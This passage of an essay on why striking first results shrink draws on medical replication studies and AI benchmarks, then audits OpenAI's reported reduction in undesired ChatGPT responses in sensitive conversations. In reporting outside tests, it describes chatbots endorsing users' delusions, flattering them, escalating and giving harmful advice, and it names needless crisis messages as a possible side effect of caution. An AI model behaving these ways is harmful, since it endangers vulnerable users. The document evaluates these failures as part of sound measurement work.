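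Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2016), in *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, tested a similar prediction on research into the causes and signs of disease. They collected 663 pooled analyses, each linking a risk factor or biological marker to one of 12 diseases, and traced the first study on each link. In 256 cases, the first study and the pooled analysis both found a significant effect in the same direction. Even so, 150 of these first studies (59%) overstated the effect by more than 50%, and 97 by more than 100%. The largest study on each link agreed much better with the pooled result.

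The 256 cases exclude first studies that reported a link the pooled analysis did not support. There were 103 of these among the 359 first studies that reported a significant effect. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues counted a first study as replicated if the pooled analysis agreed with it and the first study overstated the effect by less than 100%. About 44% of the significant first studies met that standard, but the rate varied widely by field. It was 6.3% for genetic studies in psychiatry and 86.4% for studies of thinking and behaviour. True genetic effects are typically tiny, so a small study can detect one only by overestimating it. The researchers found no link between a journal's citation rate and whether its results held up.

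A pilot trial is a small first test that helps researchers decide whether to run a larger trial of a treatment. The preprint *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 pilots with the larger trials that followed. The programmes tested aimed to reduce smoking, drinking, violence or behaviour that spreads sexually transmitted infections. The team looked for features that help a pilot succeed but are hard to keep at scale, such as having highly trained experts deliver the programme. When such a feature was in the pilot but not the larger trial, the effect fell by 0.38 standard deviations on average.

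Even when the pilot didn't have the feature in question, the effect in the larger trial was only 33% to 49% of the pilot's. Other differences between the trials could explain part of the drop, but selection probably contributed too, because a disappointing pilot seldom leads to funding for a larger trial.

### Highly cited trials that held up

Not every sample shows significant inflation in first results. da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, looked at 89 studies of treatments with more than 2,000 citations each and found suitable later evidence for 24. By their main criteria, 20 of those 24 results held up. On average, the original effects were 1.03 times as large as the later ones, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.21. Other calculations put the ratio as high as 1.14, but none showed significant inflation.

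Most of the later evidence came from pooled analyses that included the original study, which would make agreement look better than it was. The researchers removed the original study where they could, and the results barely changed, which is evidence against the view that prominent clinical findings are usually exaggerated.

This record is compatible with the others because its researchers selected studies for citations, while Pereira and colleagues selected for effect size, and few of the famous trials had very large effects. Among the 17 randomized trials with later evidence, only one reported a ratio of at least 5 or at most 0.2. It tested the removal of blood clots after a stroke, and its odds ratio for improved disability was 6, with an interval from 2 to 18. The later estimate of 4.04 showed that the treatment works but that the first figure was too high.

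The famous studies were also larger, with a median of 332 patients, against 99 in the trials that Nagendran and colleagues followed up. Most appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Da Costa and colleagues usually used each trial's stated main outcome, which makes it harder to pick a result that was large by chance. They suggest that trial registration and fuller reporting may have improved matters since the 1990s, but call this tentative because earlier surveys used different methods.

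An average close to 1 can also hide large changes in single studies. In one lung cancer trial, a new drug halved the risk of progression, but a later trial found no reduction. In another study, the cancer responded to treatment in 13% of patients at first and 27% later. The researchers found no suitable later evidence for 65 of the 89 studies, so nobody knows whether those results would have held up as well.

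A trial's timing seems to matter as well as its size. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) compared 82 trials of more than 10,000 participants with smaller trials of the same treatments. The two kinds gave similar results overall, but the smaller trials published before the very large ones were more favourable to the treatment, as we would expect if early successes are more likely to be published.

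### When one result is enough

Doctors learned that insulin helps people with diabetes and that a defibrillator can restart a heart without needing randomized trials. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) explain such cases by comparing the effect with what would have happened without treatment. Even a few cases can be convincing if a stable condition changes suddenly after treatment, but a recovery after treatment proves little if the condition comes and goes by itself, as migraine does.

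Their simplest example is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. It had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds. The researchers count half a success for those two hours to avoid dividing by zero, which gives

rate ratio = 1 ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

One case can show that the technique works, but not how often, and people tend to report successes. Glasziou and colleagues found only one published series, in which the technique worked for 15 of 19 children. They thought this was enough to recommend it without a randomized trial. Comparing it with a similarly good technique would still require a trial.

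One proposed rule of thumb is that an effect is very likely to be real if its rate ratio is above 10 and its P value is below 0.01. The threshold of 10 comes from simulations of confounding, which arises when treated and untreated patients differ in some other way that affects the outcome. Such a difference would usually have to be implausibly strong to produce a ratio above 5 to 10. But confounding can plausibly produce ratios of about 2, and observational studies with ratios of that size misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta-carotene until randomized trials corrected the findings.

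GRADE, a system many guideline panels use to rate the certainty of medical evidence, similarly lets panels raise their rating of non-randomized studies by one level if the risk ratio is above 2 or below 0.5, and by two levels if above 5 or below 0.2. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) limits this to pooled estimates from well-conducted studies, so a single study with a large effect would not qualify.

The chatbot's result fails both parts of Glasziou and colleagues' test, with a sixfold ratio and a P value of about 0.02. A twentyfold fall in harmful answers, from 120 to 6 in 4,000, would pass easily, but it could still be caused by a fault in the scoring program. The test was not designed to rule out such faults, which can multiply a score by any amount, whereas confounders in medicine have limited strength. Sakana's faulty kernels would easily have passed a threshold of 10. When a software study reports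 an enormous ratio, the reader should check the scoring code first.

### Twyman's law

Data analysts have a saying, Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. It is named after the British media researcher Tony Twyman. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on online experiments, made it popular among software companies. In these experiments, a company shows two versions of a web page to random groups of users and compares what they do. The groups often contain millions of people, so a striking result is less likely to be due to chance, and more likely to be due to faulty software, than one from a medical pilot.

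*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments: Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. These measurements were accurate, but they made a worse product look successful. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were useless.

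Sometimes a very large first result is right. In 2012 a Bing employee tried a small change to how ads displayed their headlines, an idea that had been set aside for months as a low priority. Revenue rose so sharply that it set off an alarm meant to catch errors. The team found no error, and the 12% gain held up when they repeated the experiment several times. The change was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

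Kohavi has reported that only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Bing improved what they were meant to improve. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas really help, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The tests will find 80 of the good ideas. Each of the 900 useless ideas has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, so there will also be about 22 false successes, or 22% of all apparent successes. The chatbot test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a true reduction of 40%. If every test had a 20% chance of detecting a real improvement, the tests would find only 20 of the good ideas, and more than half of the apparent successes would be false.

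### A hundredfold gain on ARC-AGI-3

Very large gains in AI can also be real. In the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test, an AI system plays unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%, according to its revised paper from April. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model on the harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies.

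That is a 125-fold increase. A ratio like this can come from a small absolute gain when the baseline is close to zero, but here the absolute difference is also large, at 62 percentage points. Chance can't explain it, because even if the test had only 50 independent tasks and the score worked like a simple success rate, the standard error would be about 7 points. The foundation ran the test itself and does not sell models, which removes one common reason for doubt. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation calls the result "a meaningful step change".

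GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test that day with a different harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it keeps as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

The scores below for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and for GPT-6 Astra without reasoning come from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

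| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning switched off | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The most widely repeated comparison was 99.9% against 7.8%, a 12.8-fold gain. The two scores came from different models on different harnesses, and TNW admits that its first report made the mistake of comparing them directly. On the Standard harness alone, the new model scored 8.0 times as high as the old one. The change of harness accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6.

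The older model would also have gained from a better harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If the 7.8% also tripled, the older model would reach about 23%, and GPT-6 Astra's lead with the better harness would be about 4.3-fold. So the same improvement between models can appear as 13-fold, 8-fold or roughly 4-fold, depending on each model's harness.

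The Standard harness score is the better one for comparing models from different companies. A customer who will run GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own settings may care more about the 99.9% score, which also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The gain is very large on either score. The scores do not show what caused it, because the models may differ in size, training data and much else. They also do not show how far it extends to tasks unlike these games.

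### How far the medical record applies to AI

Small, selected results shrink in other fields for the same reasons as in medicine. A test with 14 harmful answers is as noisy as a trial with 14 deaths. If the chatbot's 83% reduction shrank as much as the typical very large first result in Cochrane's database, it would become about 65%. This falls between the earlier estimates from a sceptical prior (42%) and an optimistic one (76%), and it is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing else about the method.

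Large true effects are probably more common in AI than in medicine, at least between generations of models. Few treatments improve an outcome a hundredfold in six months. Anyone who judged the ARC-AGI-3 gain in September by the medical record would have expected most of it to disappear, and would very likely have been wrong. Claims about a single method on a fixed model look more like medical claims. When Wen and colleagues tuned the standard optimizer properly, the claimed twofold speed-ups fell to between 1.1 and 1.4 times.

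*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* recounts that 25 randomized trials had reported significant effects on the survival of people with HIV before potent drugs existed. Several of those benefits now look implausible. The approved treatments and the ones that later trials contradicted had shown effects of similar size, so doctors could not have told them apart that way. Then drugs arrived that did transform the disease. A field can produce false successes shortly before a real one, and a reader who has learned to distrust the early claims may be slow to accept the later one.

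AI research has no equivalent of Cochrane's database, so nobody can calculate how much its first results shrink on average. The re-tests described in earlier sections had discouraging results, but researchers often chose claims because they looked suspicious, and a random sample would probably hold up better. Repeat results are also harder to interpret when the models keep changing. If a safety method cut harmful answers by 83% on last year's chatbot and by 20% on this year's, the first result may have been inflated, or the new chatbot may already avoid most of the failures the method used to prevent. Testing the method again on the old chatbot would distinguish these explanations, if the company still makes it available. Such a repeat takes days or weeks, whereas a second medical trial can take years.

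## Working through one company's reported reduction

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The post covers conversations in which users show signs of psychosis or mania, discuss self-harm or suicide, or seem emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

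We can check this claim in the order of the earlier sections. First, we recover the counts, calculate the absolute and relative changes, and identify each baseline. Then we look for intervals and repeated runs, ask what the company selected, and examine the test items and the judge. Last, we look for hidden drawbacks and check whether anyone outside the company has repeated the result. The early steps need only the company's own pages and some arithmetic, and they often show which later steps matter most.

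### Rates and denominators

OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated the rate of undesired responses in live traffic, scored the model automatically on three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate responses.

| Measurement | Baseline | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
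| Live traffic | GPT-5, August version | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Difficult test sets | GPT-5, August version | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The headline comes from the first row. OpenAI gives the first and third rows as reductions, without the underlying rates. For the second row it gives compliance, the share of responses that match its desired behaviour, so we have to convert.

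On the self-harm set, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%. This is an absolute reduction of 14 percentage points and a relative reduction of 61% (14 ÷ 23). The same change is an 18% relative gain in compliance (14 ÷ 77), and it prevents about one failure for every seven of these conversations.

The 61% applies only to that set. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce undesired responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To judge the effect in ordinary use, we need the failure rate in live traffic, which the post omits. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million at the time, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them received one relevant response a week and the August version failed 1% of the time, a 65%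 reduction would cut weekly failures from 12,000 to 4,200. If it failed 20% of the time, the same reduction would cut them from 240,000 to 84,000.

### Two baselines

The first two rows of the table compare the same two versions of GPT-5, so the baseline model can't explain why they differ. On psychosis and mania, the gap between 65% and 89% must come from the conversations, the way OpenAI scored them, or other changes to the product. OpenAI credits the live reduction in self-harm failures to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. It had also started sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so part of the live gain may come from changes to the product other than the improved model.

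The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures differ from those for the August version in both baseline and test. We can check whether the baseline alone could explain the gap. For self-harm, the new model's risk ratio is 0.35 against the August version and 0.48 against GPT-4o. If both tests measured the same thing, the August version would have failed 0.48 ÷ 0.35, or 1.4, times as often as GPT-4o. The same calculation gives 1.7 times for psychosis and mania, and 2.9 times for emotional reliance.

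Outside evidence gives little support for such a large step backwards. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* compared ChatGPT's responses to psychotic prompts and to similar ordinary ones, which the researchers ran in August 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). The odds of an inappropriate response were 9 times higher with psychotic prompts for GPT-5 Auto (interval 4 to 21) and 14 times higher for GPT-4o (interval 6 to 37). The intervals are too wide to rank the two models, and GPT-5 Auto may not match OpenAI's baseline exactly. Differences between the tests and judges probably explain much of the gap. OpenAI could settle this by having clinicians rate the August version too.

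### The same update, scored again

The post gives no confidence intervals for its percentages. If the self-harm set had exactly 1,000 independent conversations, failures fell from 230 to 90, and the logarithmic formula gives a 95% interval of 51% to 69% for the relative reduction. That interval accounts only for sampling error.

The intervals around the clinicians' results depend on how often they rejected each model's responses, which OpenAI did not report. Clinicians rated 677, 630 and 507 responses in the three areas. These add up to the "more than 1,800" in the post, so each number presumably includes both models' responses. If the 630 self-harm responses were split evenly and clinicians rejected 40% of GPT-4o's, the interval around the 52% reduction would run from about 38% to 63%. If they rejected 20%, it would run from about 29% to 68%.

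More can be learned from two technical documents that score the same two versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared on the same day as the post, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) followed about two weeks later. Both report how often a model avoided content that the company's policies forbid. The table puts their self-harm scores for text conversations beside the post's figures for the same two versions:

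| Measurement | Failures, August version | Failures, October version | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | not given | not given | 65% |
| Difficult set in the October post | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| "Self-harm/intent", October document | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| "Self-harm/instructions", October document | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| "Self-harm/intent", November document | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
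| "Self-harm/instructions", November document | 14.2% | 5.7% | 60% |

The gain on self-harm intent disappeared in November, although the versions and the name of the test were the same. OpenAI may have changed the test items or the grading model between the two documents, or the first gain may have been partly luck. We can't tell without knowing how many items the test had.

The reductions in the other two areas were much more consistent. Mental-health failures fell by 90% in the October document and 93% in the November one, and emotional-reliance failures fell by 95% and then 96%. However, the August version's failure rate on emotional reliance was 49% in the first document and 31% in the second, so the absolute reduction was much smaller the second time.

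The November document also describes live measurements of the next model, GPT-5.1, from trials in which some users received the new model and others the old one. OpenAI says that these have "wide error bars" because undesired responses are so rare and the trials were fairly small. The October estimates may rest on more traffic, but the rarity of undesired responses affects them too. For mental health, the live trial suggested, with low confidence, a slight improvement over the October version. On the difficult set, GPT-5.1 Instant failed 11.7% of the time, about twice the October version's 5.6%. Results on a difficult set can therefore change in the opposite direction from results in live traffic.

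### Conversations chosen because a model failed

OpenAI built its difficult sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can exaggerate a new model's advantage. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but never in the same ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model fails every time and the second never does. The test shows a 100% reduction in failures, although the two models fail equally often overall.

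Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, show how strongly selection can affect a baseline. They collected ChatGPT conversations from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm, and chose excerpts where the chatbot had behaved badly. Their judge, another language model, found delusional behaviour such as endorsing a false belief in 86.2% of the original responses. When they gave the same excerpts to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the originals, the rate was only 50.3%. That would be a 42% reduction with hardly any change of model. (At least 10% of the originals came from other models and the source of another 26% is unknown, so selection may not account for all of it.)

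The choice of baseline changes the apparent progress of later models. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, which is 82% below the score of the original responses but 69% below GPT-4o's score on a fresh run. OpenAI's difficult sets should be less affected, because the company ran the August version on the new mental-health and emotional-reliance sets after building them. A fresh run removes the effect of one-off bad answers, but a new model still has an advantage when the items target its predecessor's lasting weaknesses.

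The company also chose which figure to feature. It published all three kinds of measurement, but the subtitle puts the 65–80% next to a mention of its work with more than 170 mental health experts, and a hurried reader could take that figure as the experts' finding. The experts' own figure was 39% to 52%. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a general warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

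### What the judges agreed on

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, then used them both to teach the model and to track its performance. High compliance therefore shows only that the model learned to follow the guides. The clinicians who rated the responses were better placed to judge whether the guides describe good care. But they came from the same network that wrote ideal responses for the model, so some may have recognized a style they had helped to create.

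Outsiders can't inspect the automated tests. Willison, who writes about AI software, complained that OpenAI publishes almost nothing about what these benchmarks test beyond their category names.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* emphasizes that they disagreed on up to 29%. (Its writer discloses that his partner works for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.) The disagreement also limits how low the missing rejection rates could be. Two clinicians who each reject 10% of responses can disagree on at most 20% of them, but these clinicians disagreed on at least 23%. They must therefore have rejected at least 11.5% of responses on average, and GPT-4o's rate must have been higher than that.

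Disagreement among clinicians can also make a real gain look smaller. Suppose every response is either good or bad, and each clinician independently misjudges the same share of both kinds. An agreement rate of 74% then implies that each clinician is right about 85% of the time. If they rejected 40% of GPT-4o's responses and 19% of the new model's, the correction used for validating a judge gives true rates of about 36% and 6%. The apparent 52% reduction would then be about 84%. This result depends heavily on the invented 40%, and many disagreements are probably about what good care looks like rather than mistakes. Still, the clinicians' lower figures aren't enough to prove that the automated figures are inflated.

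### Costs of the update

In the October document, the share of false answers on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, rose from 49% to 52%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 5 points, so the rise is probably real, though the safety training may not have caused it. Performance on extremism fell slightly in the same document, from 93.3% to 92.5%, but rose in the November one.

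A more likely side effect is needless caution, such as offering a crisis line to someone who is only venting about a bad day. OpenAI's October figures don't measure this. The company did check for a related side effect in a later project. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without a new safety feature.

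That later post is also harder to interpret because it reports that safe-response performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" but gives no rates. Safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, which would mean a third fewer failures, or from 60% to 90%, which would mean three quarters fewer.

A model can also get better at one part of a sensitive conversation and worse at another. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the score for detecting a crisis in mental-health scenarios rose from 8.03 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 8.95 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for the safety of the advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. In a scenario about panic attacks, the safety score dropped by two points. These results are a reason to measure both qualities, but they aren't evidence against OpenAI's October update, which didn't involve GPT-5-mini.

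### Critics and outside tests

Journalists immediately raised the gap between the chatbot's responses and users' outcomes. A report in Wired (2025) pointed out that the company had designed its own benchmarks, and that they don't show whether people in crisis will seek help sooner. Adler, in an opinion article for the New York Times, also published in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, objected that OpenAI gave no earlier figures for how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. He wants regular public reports, perhaps every quarter. The 65% reduction compares the chatbot's responses at two dates, but Adler is asking for figures on users.

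OpenAI had already conceded some of this, writing in its post that its prevalence estimates may change materially and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Wired that reliability now declined much less in long conversations but could still improve. He told Platformer that OpenAI needed to do much more work with experts on what the ideal response is.

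*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest outside check. A language model played a troubled or conspiratorial user in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded every reply. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o showed three times as much flattery, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice as GPT-5, so GPT-5 showed about two thirds less. The similarity to OpenAI's 65% is a coincidence, because this comparison uses GPT-4o as the baseline and OpenAI's does not.

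Kirgis and colleagues also ran the scenarios through the API, which software developers use to access the models. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better, which widened the gap between them to roughly sixfold. When the researchers retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Anyone who repeats a company's test through the API may therefore be testing behaviour that ChatGPT users never see, or that has changed since the company made its claim.

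Other tests support the direction of the change but not every part of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that an MIT lab found OpenAI's new model significantly improved in simulated crises. The model still faltered when users felt addicted to chatbots, which is close to the area where OpenAI reported its largest gain.

Later models did not all keep improving. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested three of them on prompts about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 gave potentially harmful responses 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44%, and GPT-5.2 29%. On two easier tests, all three scored close to 100%. The researchers tested the models through the API, without ChatGPT's other safeguards. Several of them work for the maker of Ash, a competing chatbot.

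Stamatis and colleagues' study of Ash shows what an audit of live traffic can look like. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the automated system had labelled them. Six contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Applying the rule of three to the 600, they put the failure rate below 0.50%, but most of those conversations carried no such risk. Among the conversations that did, six successes out of six mean the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%. OpenAI has far more traffic and could collect hundreds of relevant cases.

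### The missing figures

The live failure rates before and after the update would change the assessment most, if OpenAI also published how many conversations they were based on and how it found those conversations. We could then convert the 65% reduction into an absolute reduction, calculate a confidence interval, and see how often the chatbot still fails. A randomized comparison of the two versions during the same weeks would be better still, because users in October may have brought different problems from users in August.

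Next, we would want the clinicians' rejection rates for GPT-4o, the August version and the October version, to separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of the judge. Third, we would want the rate of needless crisis messages in ordinary conversations. More runs of the difficult sets would add less, since the large gains there have already appeared twice.

The update probably reduced undesired responses, and substantially for psychosis and emotional reliance. The evidence is weaker for self-harm. The reported 65% to 80% reduction is plausible for live traffic, but only OpenAI has the data to confirm it.

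### How much evidence a decision needs

Whether that is enough depends on what someone intends to do with it. Let p be the probability that the gain is real, B the benefit if it is, L the loss if it isn't, and C the cost of adopting the change either way. Adopting it is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L + C, which we can rearrange as

p > (L + C) ÷ (B + L)

For OpenAI, replacing the August version was cheap and easy to undo. With invented values of 10 for the benefit, 1 for the loss and 1 for the cost, the company needs to be only 18% sure that the update helps. Even the clinicians' results would be enough to justify the replacement, unless the update caused serious harm elsewhere.

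If a clinic lets patients use ChatGPT without staff supervision because of a gain that doesn't exist, a patient may die. With a loss of 100 and the other values unchanged, the clinic needs to be 92% sure the gain is real. It can lower that threshold by making the decision easier to reverse. If staff read every conversation during a trial period and can step in, the loss might fall to 5 and the cost rise to 2, which would lower the threshold to 47%.

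DT Next reports that two weeks before the October post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "mitigated" the mental-health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. OpenAI could switch that content off again in a day, but this would not fully reverse the decision. Users may by then have grown attached to the chatbot, and withdrawing the content could hurt the people the safeguards are meant to protect. The decision therefore needs strong evidence on emotional reliance beforehand, including evidence from outside the company.

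The clinic also needs to know how often the chatbot fails. A 65% reduction could leave one bad response in about 300 if the August version failed 1% of the time, or one in 14 if it failed 20% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the clinic would need about 300 relevant conversations with no failures.
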